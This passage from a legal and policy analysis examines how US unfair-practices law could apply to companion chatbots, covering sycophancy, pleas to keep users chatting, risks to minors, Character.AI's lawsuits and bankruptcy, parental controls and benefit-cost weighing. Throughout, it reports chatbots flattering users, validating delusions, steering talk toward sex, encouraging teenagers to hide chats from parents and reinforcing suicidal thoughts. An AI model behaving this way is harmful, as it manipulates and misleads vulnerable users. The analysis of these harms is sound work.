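Telling a chatbot to stop flattering may not fully work either. Ibrahim and colleagues needed a second step to make their chatbot neutral, and ordinary users cannot take that step. The woman who had felt less lonely while travelling also told her companion that she disliked how it steered conversations towards sex. She argued with it, but its behaviour did not change.

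Turning down a chatbot's warmth might not reduce attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so someone who lowered a very warm chatbot to that level could become more attached to it. This is only a possibility for companies to test, because the researchers' scale does not correspond to the controls in any commercial product. A setting would be a much better defence if the company could show that it reliably reduced unwarranted agreement and that users knew about it.

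When the tractor company finally sent out a full warning in 1980, it also offered customers a free fuel cap that prevented the eruptions. The chatbot equivalent would be to correct the flattery as well as disclose it.

### Whose judgment counts

Most adults may be able to manage a flattering chatbot even if some cannot. Section 45(n) refers only to "consumers" and does not specify whether a court should consider the average user or the most vulnerable. A company would argue for the average user. Almost any popular product has a few customers who cannot control their use of it, and if their difficulties settled the question, hardly any injury would count as avoidable.

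The best answer comes from the case about advertisements for fraudulent cures cited in the 1980 letter. The FTC banned the advertisements outright instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because seriously ill cancer patients were so susceptible to them. The FTC added that "undue influence" is hard to define, and that it uses this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. Repeated pleas to a suicidal user who is trying to end a conversation might meet that standard, though ordinary praise would not.

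In deception cases, when a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges its effect on a reasonable member of that group. By analogy, a similar approach could apply to a companion app marketed to lonely or grieving people. This approach is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells to almost everyone, although many of its users are vulnerable.

The idea of consumer choice is hardest to apply to people in a psychiatric crisis. Someone in a manic episode may feel certain that a reckless plan is brilliant, and would probably assume that a warning about flattery was meant for other people. The illness impairs the judgment that the legal test depends on. Relatives might see the danger, but the statutory test is whether the injury was avoidable "by consumers themselves", so a relative's ability to intervene should not count against the user.

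The opinions by McKeown and Clark confirm that a regulator does not need to prove that the company knew about such users. But a regulator can more easily accuse a company of taking advantage of an obstacle to free choice if the company knew about it. OpenAI's published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis would help prove that OpenAI knew.

A chatbot company may also learn about a particular person's condition. A magazine advertiser cannot tell which readers are ill, but people often tell a chatbot about their diagnosis, and the company's software can look for signs of crisis. If the Californian who sued OpenAI in July 2026 proves that he told ChatGPT about his delusions, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that he should have protected himself, because he had given the product clear evidence that he could not.

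This suggests a narrow charge that the company kept validating users' delusions, or pleading with users to stay, after those users had shown clear signs of a crisis. This charge would not require treating all adults as incapable, and it would leave other users free to choose a companion that always takes their side. Its weakness is that crisis detection produces many false alarms, so a company that responded to every warning sign would also interrupt many adults who were in no danger.

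## Companion bots used by minors

Section 45(n) has no separate test for children, so a regulator still has to prove all three conditions. The user's age matters most to the second, whether users could reasonably have avoided the injury. A company can plausibly argue that an adult could have read the warning, changed the settings or deleted the app, but that argument is much weaker when the user is 14. Children understand less of the risk than adults do, and the parents who might protect them often cannot see the conversation. Age also affects whether there is substantial injury and whether benefits outweigh it. Sexual role-play that an adult has chosen may do no harm, but the same conversation can injure a child, and adults' enjoyment of it does not justify offering it to children.

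### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. A third had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person. But most users spent more time with their real friends.

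The Pew Research Center's figures are lower. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 64 per cent used chatbots of any kind and about three in ten used them daily. ChatGPT was used by 59 per cent of teenagers and Character.AI by only 9 per cent. Sixteen per cent said they used chatbots for casual conversation, and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

The surveys' results differ partly because Common Sense counted anyone who had tried a companion even once, and described companions in a way that could also fit a general assistant. Pew's 12 per cent is the safer figure for a complaint about emotional reliance. It still represents about 2.5 million teenagers, though neither survey measured how many had become dependent.

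### The evidence of harm to under-18s

The main trials described earlier recruited adults, so they do not show whether flattery or simulated affection affects teenagers more strongly than adults. A regulator would argue that it probably does, because adolescents are still learning to judge risk and manage relationships.

Some of the direct evidence comes from adults posing as children. In 2025, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots through accounts registered to minors. They logged 669 interactions that they considered harmful, or about one every five minutes. The results show what the chatbots would say to a child's account, but the testers were looking for failures, so the count doesn't measure how often real children have such interactions or how the interactions affect them.

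The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) similarly alleges that Character.AI's chatbots exposed young users to sexualised and violent content, encouraged them to take illegal drugs, and encouraged them to hide content from their parents. The last allegation would be unusually valuable if a regulator could prove it, because it would show that the product weakened the main protection a child has.

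Researchers at Drexel University read 318 Reddit posts about over-reliance on Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described distress, difficulty disengaging, and cycles of quitting and relapse. These accounts resemble this report's definition of emotional dependence more closely than anything in the adult trials. However, people who post about a problem are not a representative sample, and the researchers could not verify anyone's age or compare these users with similar teenagers who had never used a companion bot.

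The most serious evidence consists of allegations in lawsuits. Besides the Raine case against OpenAI, several families have sued Character.AI over teenagers' deaths or self-harm, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Two suits in Colorado accuse the company and Google of seriously harming "thousands if not millions of children", as MLex reported in *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025). Without supporting data, that number is only rhetoric.

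Death and self-harm are substantial injuries at any age. A user's age matters most to the substantial injury condition when the conversation is sexual. The law has long treated sexual exploitation as harmful to children, and the FTC may consider that policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its finding. The agency would still want proof of consequences, such as treatment or time out of school, because its rule on emotional distress makes no exception for minors.

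### What the FTC has expected of children and parents

In May 1997 the FTC charged that R.J. Reynolds had used the cartoon character Joe Camel in a campaign that led children to start or continue smoking. The FTC's *In the Matter of R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1997) pleaded all three conditions of the unfairness test. On avoidability, it alleged that many minors "do not adequately comprehend" how risky smoking is or how serious nicotine addiction can be. It did not discuss whether parents could have stopped them from smoking.

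A complaint about companion chatbots could make almost the same allegation, but it would be harder to support. Public health authorities had concluded well before 1997 that cigarettes were addictive and deadly, and most states had already banned their sale to minors. There is no comparable medical consensus about chatbots.

The Joe Camel case also divided the FTC over causation. The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. Three years earlier, the agency had closed an investigation into the same campaign because it found no evidence linking the advertisements to increased smoking among children. In *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, Azcuenaga saw nothing in the newer material to change that conclusion and wrote that "intuition alone" could not justify a complaint.

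The majority had evidence that, after the campaign began, Camel's share of smokers under 18 came to exceed its share of adult smokers. But this could have happened because children who already smoked switched to Camel. A regulator would face a similar problem if it showed only that depressed teenagers were more likely to use companion chatbots.

Reynolds dropped Joe Camel in July 1997. The FTC dismissed its complaint in January 1999, after the tobacco companies had agreed with the states to stop using cartoons, so no judge resolved the dispute.

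The most useful court ruling is *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), in which John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, held that billing parents for their children's in-app purchases without the parents' informed consent was unfair. From November 2011 Amazon let children buy virtual items inside apps and charged their parents' accounts, at first without asking for a password. Amazon argued that parents could have switched on its parental controls or asked for refunds. Coughenour reasoned that someone who downloads a game labelled free has no reason to expect charges, and that time spent pursuing a refund is a further injury. Amazon dropped its appeal the next year, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

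This reasoning would help a parent who thinks of a chatbot as a homework tool. In Pew's survey, 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51 per cent of their parents said their teenager did. Even if all those parents were right, about one in five teenage users had a parent who didn't know. A parent has no reason to look for controls on a product they don't know their child is using. An emotional attachment also won't appear on a credit card statement, whereas Amazon's charges eventually did. That makes the harm harder for a parent to avoid, but also harder for a regulator to prove.

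In 2022, the FTC charged that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had acted unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default while matching children and teenagers with strangers. According to the complaint, some young players encountered bullying, threats and sexual harassment. Epic's employees had urged it to make voice chat opt-in as early as 2017, but when the company added a switch to turn voice chat off, players had trouble finding the switch. The settlement requires Epic to keep chat off for children unless a parent consents, and for teenagers unless the teenager or a parent consents.

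The connection between company and harm should be closer for companion chatbots than for *Fortnite*, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own product, while *Fortnite*'s dangers came from other players. Epic's remedy is also easy to adapt. A company could set every minor's account to block romantic role-play, unprompted messages and pleas to stay when the user says goodbye, without requiring a parent to change the settings.

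### NGL and the limits of a charge about teenagers

The NGL case of July 2024 comes closest to emotional manipulation. The FTC charged the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, over their fake messages and, separately, for marketing the app to children and teenagers while knowing that such apps harmed them. The company and two co-founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Bans Anonymous Messaging App From Offering App to Kids Under 18*.

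NGL called its app "a safe space for teens". Holyoak (2024) noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the company also claimed to filter out cyberbullying, which the complaint alleges was widespread. A parent who looked into the app would have found reassurance instead of a warning. The company's safety claims can therefore be relevant to whether parents could avoid the harm, as well as to whether it deceived them.

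Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman six months later, supported the NGL complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He agreed that NGL had acted unfairly by sending distressing messages "tailormade to manipulate the vulnerable teenage psyche" to sell subscriptions. But on the marketing count, he denied that marketing an anonymous messaging app to teenagers is always unfair. He argued that a categorical rule would raise grave constitutional concerns and would be bad policy because anonymity can benefit teenagers.

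Given this distinction, Ferguson would probably reject a claim that companion chatbots are inherently unfair to teenagers. A charge that a company sent teenagers guilt-laden messages and then asked them to pay would describe conduct much closer to what he condemned. In explaining why anonymity can protect teenagers from lasting damage to their reputations, Ferguson also described them as people "whose brains and ability to assess risk are still developing". A regulator could use the same premise to argue that teenagers cannot reasonably avoid manipulation.

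Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far the NGL case reaches. The law firm Perkins Coie considered it unclear whether the FTC could ban minors from other services or had done so here only because the alleged conduct was so extreme. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) objected that the count rested on the mere fact of marketing to minors and did not identify particular actions as violations. IAPP's *A view from DC* takes the middle position that marketing such an app to teenagers becomes unfair when the company ignores known risks and does not design the product to reduce them. That reading fits chatbots well, but as commentary on a settlement it has no authority in court.

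In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Department of Justice, alleging risks and harm to young users. The chatbot is part of Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders cannot tell which behaviour it challenged or how it addressed whether users could reasonably avoid the harm. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. Ferguson, who had not taken part in the closed meeting that approved the referral, considered the complaint a misuse of Section 5 that conflicted with the First Amendment. The department does not appear to have filed the case.

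Despite the dissents, there was concern about chatbots among Republican commissioners. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) supported the FTC's September 2025 study of companion chatbots. He contrasted familiar platforms, which have known risks and offer parental controls, with chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm. He wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations showed violations of the law.

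Of these cases, only Amazon's produced a court ruling on the merits. No court has yet decided whether a teenager can reasonably avoid emotional manipulation by software, or how much supervision to expect of parents.

### Character.AI from *Garcia* to the auction

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had begun using the app in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her complaint, which alleged that an emotionally manipulative, human-like chatbot drew Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

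The complaint also said that his parents sent him to a therapist and took away his phone, but that neither they nor the therapist understood the chatbot's role in his life. If that account is accurate, the parents responded to the signs they could see and still could not avoid the injury. Character.AI could have replied that a parent who confiscates a phone can check what is on it.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and also addressed whether a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI asked to appeal on the speech question, arguing that its users have a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

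By then the company had introduced a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it did so in late November. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The changes undermine any claim that the company could not separate minors from the feature at issue.

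Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, and Kentucky brought its own suit the same month. Jones reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October, after the settlement. No jury heard the evidence, so the case produced detailed allegations but no finding that the chatbot's design caused Setzer's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs. Neither account separates the cost of the chat limits from the company's other troubles, so the bankruptcy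 does not prove that protecting teenagers is ruinous, though other companies may cite it as proof.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They were concerned that the limits on minors' access were incomplete, that no law or order required them, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set.

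The coalition had grown to 42 members by late November, when it objected to the proposed sale. More than 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts for sale belonged to registered minors, whose chats covered subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the coalition also argued that the chatbot service itself appears to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that the coalition also argued that the platform cannot change ownership without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

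The states had some success. On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

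Leaving those accounts out protects the children's data, but it does not determine how the new owner will treat children who sign up later. The announcement says the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's high safety standards, but does not mention an enforceable ban on open-ended chat for minors. The account of any child the company has mistaken for an adult would presumably transfer with the adults' accounts. The models will transfer too, and Jones points out that deleting children's chats does not necessarily remove what a model learned from them.

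The FTC faced a similar problem with Reynolds's Joe Camel campaign. After Reynolds withdrew the campaign, the FTC still asked the company to sign an enforceable order not to resume it. Character.AI's voluntary limits are evidence that safer designs are possible, but they are weak evidence that the danger has passed, since the company is about to give up the product.

### Parental controls, age checks and teen versions

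OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and turn off its memory. The parent cannot normally read the conversations but may receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Parents could not have used these controls before they were introduced, so the controls are not evidence that earlier injuries were avoidable.

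Parental controls are a better defence to later claims, but an incomplete one. The parent has to know that the child uses ChatGPT, the teenager has to agree to link the accounts, and either can later unlink them. Families in which parents and children talk openly are the most likely to set up the link and keep it, while a teenager who hides a companion bot from their parents is probably at greater risk. A company that knows few parents use its controls can hardly rely on them to make the harm reasonably avoidable.

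In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls to bans because families differ in what they want. Ambrose proposes an optional "child flag" on phones and computers. Parents would set it once on each device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Parents would not have to configure every chatbot separately, and adults would not have to prove their age. The flag would not protect a child whose parents never set it or who uses somebody else's device.

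Age checks do not depend on parents, but they are sometimes wrong. Suppose a companion app has 20 million adult users and 2 million minors. A system that correctly identifies 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults would miss 200,000 children and treat a million adults as children. Those adults would have to accept a restricted product or prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A court would count that burden against the regulator under the third condition.

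The million adults wrongly flagged as minors would lose a lot if the company blocked all open-ended chat, but little if it removed only guilt-tripping farewells and upgrade prompts during emotional conversations. A charge limited to such practices therefore needs a less accurate age check than a ban on open-ended chat would, and perhaps none at all if the company drops the practices for everyone.

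General assistants increasingly combine age checks with a teen version. In January 2026 OpenAI began using behaviour and account details to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. Those users get a version that limits sexual, romantic and violent role-play. OpenAI also applies the restrictions when it is unsure of someone's age, which makes the safer version the default, as the Epic settlement did.

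A teen version helps a company answer only the charges it was built to address. Blocking sexual role-play does not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a 15-year-old that all her friends are against her. A company that relied on its teen version in an unfairness case would need to show that the version also flatters less, using tests based on the kinds of quarrels and worries that teenagers bring to it. Ambrose warns policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", and the lack of trials on minors gives that warning some force. But the harm is plausible enough, and testing for it cheap enough, that a large company would struggle to justify not running the tests.

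### Teenagers who need someone to talk to

Restrictions on chatbots may cut some teenagers off from help. Ambrose raises this objection to bans, and the two concurring commissioners made a similar one in the NGL case. Ferguson, citing Holyoak, argued that anonymity can encourage at-risk teenagers to ask for help they would otherwise be too uncomfortable to seek. A chatbot offers some of the same privacy and is available at any hour, and a teenager whose problems involve their parents may have no one else to confide in.

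In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, about 13 per cent had used AI chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 93 per cent of those users found the advice helpful. That is a real benefit, but the percentage probably overstates it. Adults in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering advice more highly, and some young people may likewise have found a reply helpful only because it agreed with them.

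The objection is persuasive against a rule that keeps teenagers off chatbots entirely. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers removed harmless conversations along with dangerous ones, and some of the users it turned away may have moved to apps with fewer safeguards. The company at least reduced their time in stages, starting with a limit of two hours a day, instead of ending the chats overnight as Replika's owner had ended erotic role-play. Parental alerts may also deter teenagers from starting conversations they fear a parent will hear about.

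The objection is weak against a charge that targets particular practices. A chatbot can listen to a frightened teenager at night without claiming to love them, begging them to stay or asking for money, and it can suggest an adult they might trust. Ordinary agreement is a harder case. A teenager describing a fight with an abusive father needs the chatbot to believe them, while one describing a fight over homework may need it to ask what the father said. The chatbot has only the teenager's account to go on, and if a company trained it to doubt every such account to protect teenagers in the second situation, it would fail those who are being abused.

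## Benefits to users and how to weigh them against harm

A chatbot that takes frightened teenagers at their word does some good, even if it sometimes accepts a false account. Under the third condition of the unfairness test, a regulator has to count that benefit. People disagree about which benefits should count, but not seriously about whether chatbots have any.

The FTC's 1980 letter refers to benefits "that the sales practice also produces". A practice produces only the benefits that would disappear if the company stopped it. A regulator should therefore compare the chatbot with the nearest workable design that lacks the challenged practice, not with having no chatbot at all. If the charge is that a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay, the alternative is the same chatbot with a friendly goodbye. If the charge is flattery, the alternative is a chatbot that is equally warm and available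 but tells users when they seem to be wrong.

### How the baseline decides the case

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how to weigh benefits against harm in January 2014, when Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made inside apps. Once a parent had typed a password, Apple often let anyone holding the device buy more items for fifteen minutes, and did not tell the parent. Three commissioners approved the settlement, and Joshua Wright dissented. Wright compared tens of thousands of complaints with about 50 billion app downloads, and a hypothetical $325 million of harm with Apple's tens of billions of dollars in sales. The harm looked tiny in both comparisons. He also warned that changing the design to protect some customers would "reduce the value of the platform for some other users", as quoted in The Hill's *FTC Republican*.

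In *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, Ohlhausen (2015), one of the three who approved the settlement, replied that Wright had weighed the wrong things. The FTC had challenged Apple's silence about the fifteen-minute window, not the window itself. The only benefits of that silence were the money Apple saved by not showing a notice and the time customers saved by not reading one. The FTC had reasoned the same way in the tractor case, where it weighed the burns against the $2.8 million cost of a warning and did not count the usefulness of tractors.

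Wright's approach would make a case against ChatGPT almost impossible to win. Hundreds of millions of people use it for work, study and advice, and no plausible estimate of the harm from flattery would exceed the value of those uses. Ohlhausen objected that such a method would "stack the deck against consumers, in favor of large companies", since a company with more good products could do more harm before its conduct counted as unfair.

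A regulator can also choose a baseline that favors its case. It could blame the practice for every crisis among a chatbot's users while crediting it only with the small benefits the practice itself produces. Or it could compare the product with a chatbot nobody knows how to build, one that never flatters or offends and costs nothing to test. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues used comparison chatbots that were deliberately disapproving or cold, so a regulator who treated their main results as the effect of removing flattery from an ordinary product would probably overstate the harm.

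The FTC's current leadership has endorsed even-handed comparison, at least for rules. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said that a properly made rule establishes a baseline and applies the same assumptions to every option. Mufarrige also defended the FTC's decision to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate large numbers of customer reviews, complaining that the original case had ignored "the obvious countervailing benefits AI provides". A chatbot company would cite this to argue that the benefits of AI in general should be weighed against the harm. But the Rytr complaint challenged a service for what it could produce, which put the value of the service at issue, whereas a charge against one behaviour of a chatbot leaves the rest of the service in place.

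### Where the measured benefits come from

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that warmth helps. The study randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for fifteen minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. A general assistant told to be formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. The companion did better mainly because people felt heard, which explained more than twice as much of its advantage over the assistant as the quality of its conversation did.

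In a week-long experiment by the same team, 314 people talked to the companion for fifteen minutes a day and felt about 6 points less lonely after each session. After the sessions, they were also less lonely on average than 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, so the study does not show that the relief accumulated.

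Pressure to keep chatting cannot explain these results, because the researchers fixed the length of the sessions. Flattery is harder to rule out. The companion was instructed to be caring and friendly but not overly enthusiastic, and to measure whether users felt heard, they were asked, among other things, whether it had put itself in their shoes. A person might say yes because the chatbot understood them or because it took their side.

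The benefit also depends on what else people would have been doing. In a smaller experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness rose by about 5 points among people who sat alone with their thoughts for fifteen minutes. Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did, while watching YouTube had no clear effect. But in the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, three weeks of daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships compared with three weeks of word games. Some of the apparent benefit of company may therefore come from having something to do.

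Chatbots designed for therapy have produced larger gains. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, which university researchers trained on established methods of psychotherapy. They gave it to 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and compared them with 104 similar people who had no access. After eight weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Those percentages measure change from each group's starting point, and some people improve without treatment, so the chatbot's effect was probably smaller.

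Therabot's users wrote to it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, which suggests that availability was part of its value. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, thought they were also comfortable with it because it would not judge them. But a chatbot can avoid judging users without agreeing with them. For example, when a user feels overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest stepping back to ask why. The researchers also reviewed its conversations and were ready to intervene in an emergency, which most providers of commercial companions cannot promise.

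The largest of the newer trials had a similar safeguard, in which the chatbot, Kai, alerted a human support team when it detected acute distress, according to EurekAlert!, a research news service. The trial's paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026), found that Kai improved anxiety, depression and well-being among distressed university students. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 995 students took part and that, after twelve weeks, the chatbot had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than a waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better for anxiety than waiting, which makes the chatbot's advantage over it less impressive than it sounds.

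The trial most relevant to pressure tactics tested Flourish, the wellness app that, in the audit described earlier, let every user leave without urging them to stay. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. The app's users reported slightly more positive emotion and belonging, and their loneliness fell a little faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably. Flourish does use badges and streaks to reward people for returning. Its chatbot also recommends activities with other people, so the gains may come as much from those activities as from the conversations.

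Two of the trial's authors work for Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the audit that gave Flourish its clean record. A defendant would raise these interests if a regulator cited Flourish as the model alternative, although they do not invalidate either study.

The most dramatic claimed benefit is preventing suicide. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month, and 30 of them said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a few were right, that is a benefit few consumer products can match. But the survey had no comparison group, and it could not include people who had given up on Replika within a month or had died. It also took place in late 2021, when clinical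 psychologists had written some of Replika's dialogue and the app referred anyone who mentioned suicide to a crisis line.

The students valued Replika because it was always available, didn't judge them and made conversation. It can do all of this without begging them to stay. Five students complained that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable, so for them the sales practices reduced the benefit.

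Long sessions do not seem necessary either. Therabot's users spent about six hours with it over the whole trial, and Flourish's users needed only 5 to 20 minutes a week. In the week-long loneliness study, people who sent more messages felt slightly more relief, but participants chose how much to write, so those who were already benefiting may have written more.

None of these trials compared a chatbot with the most similar honest version of it. The pilot study *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, but the two chatbots differ in much more than flattery. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering model with a neutral one, and people who used the flattering one ended slightly less satisfied with their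 social lives. A company can therefore use the existing evidence to make a good case for warmth and constant availability, but the evidence offers very little support for unwarranted agreement or pleas for users to stay.

### Whether wanting a chatbot proves that it helps

Companies can also cite their customers' preferences as evidence of benefit. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, some of the model's remaining users protested, although they could use a newer model in the same app. Economists usually treat such preferences as evidence of benefit, since people tend to know what improves their own lives. A regulator who dismissed the protests as a symptom of dependence would be assuming that the chatbot made users dependent, which the regulator has to prove.

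The protests show that people valued GPT-4o, but not why. Users lost its familiar style, their shared history with it, its warmth and its flattery all at once. Some objected that its successor was cold. That complaint supports making the successor warmer, but it would support flattery only if users would also have rejected a model that was equally warm but more honest.

People can also want something that does them little good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, many participants grew more attached to a chatbot they enjoyed less. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, enjoyment did not explain why people kept chatting after a manipulative farewell. A company that cited this extra time as proof of benefit would be defending the manipulation by pointing to its effect.

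Preferences can also understate a product's benefits. In the fifteen-minute experiment on loneliness, people felt about 9 points less lonely after talking to the chatbot, on a 100-point scale, than they had expected to feel. People who have never tried a companion chatbot may therefore underrate it, and a regulator should not treat the public's distaste for such products as evidence that they are worthless.

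App reviews suggest that the value of a chatbot's company varies greatly between products. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5 per cent of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars out of five, compared with 3.96 for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that lonely people may be more generous reviewers. But relief from loneliness is a more natural defence for a companion app than for a general assistant that people mostly use for other things.

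A company could get better evidence by letting users try two equally warm versions of a chatbot, only one of which agreed with them regardless of the facts, and choose one. It could then reveal which was which, show users an answer in which the flattering version had misled them, and ask them to choose again. If most still chose the flattering version, a regulator would have to take that preference seriously. If most switched away from it, their first choice would have depended on not knowing what they were getting.

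### What a remedy would cost

The burdens of a remedy count in the company's favor. The 1980 letter, as quoted in TechFreedom's *The FTC Used to Care About Tradeoffs*, gives the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data. The omission may make it harder to choose a product, but it may also lower the price. Testing a chatbot for flattery also costs money, and companies may pass that cost on to users.

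A larger worry is that a company under threat of a lawsuit would make its chatbot cold. In the loneliness experiment, the formal assistant provided 6.6 points less relief than the caring companion. This rough comparison suggests that if an order led a company to remove all warmth, lonely users could lose most of the benefit they now receive. But that loss would come from a poorly designed remedy. A machine-like tone does not make flattery less persuasive, so a colder chatbot would comfort people less without protecting them from bad advice.

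A company could also overcorrect by training a model to find fault with users. Users who wanted help would then get lectures, sometimes when they were right and the chatbot was wrong. A company could detect this problem with the earlier test of two quarrelling sisters if it checked for undue blame as well as undue reassurance. A chatbot that tells each sister she is to blame has the same defect as one that tells each she is blameless, because its verdict depends on who is asking and not on the facts.

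False alarms are a serious drawback of any remedy that relies on detecting a crisis. OpenAI estimated that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 630 people who showed these signs and 9,993 who did not, so about 94 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. If it only becomes more careful about endorsing drastic plans, the people wrongly flagged lose little, but if it ends the conversation or alerts a relative, many of them will be rightly angry and may stop confiding in it.

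Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If a testing programme costs $2 million a year, a company with 800 million users pays a quarter of a cent per user, while a start-up with 200,000 pays $10. Mufarrige described a similar concern from an FTC workshop on consumer data, where one panellist said limits on behavioural advertising could entrench dominant firms and keep new ones out. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a standard test that any company can run, or by forbidding specific messages instead of requiring an elaborate programme.

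Leaving the practice alone also affects competition. Mufarrige argued that firms that hide their prices hurt rivals that disclose theirs. Flattering chatbots could likewise draw customers away from honest ones. An order against only one company could make this worse by sending its users to a more flattering rival.

### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the harm any product does. Suppose that a flattering design causes severe harm to an additional 0.1 per cent of its users each year, compared with an honest design, and that each case costs $10,000 in treatment, lost earnings and other losses. The expected injury is 0.001 × $10,000, or $10 per user per year. To outweigh the harm, flattery would have to be worth more than $10 a year to the average user, beyond what the honest design provides.

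| Assumption | Expected injury per user per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% excess harm at $10,000 a case | $10 |
| Excess harm falls to 0.01% | $1 |
| Excess harm rises to 0.5% | $50 |
| Cost falls to $2,000 a case | $2 |
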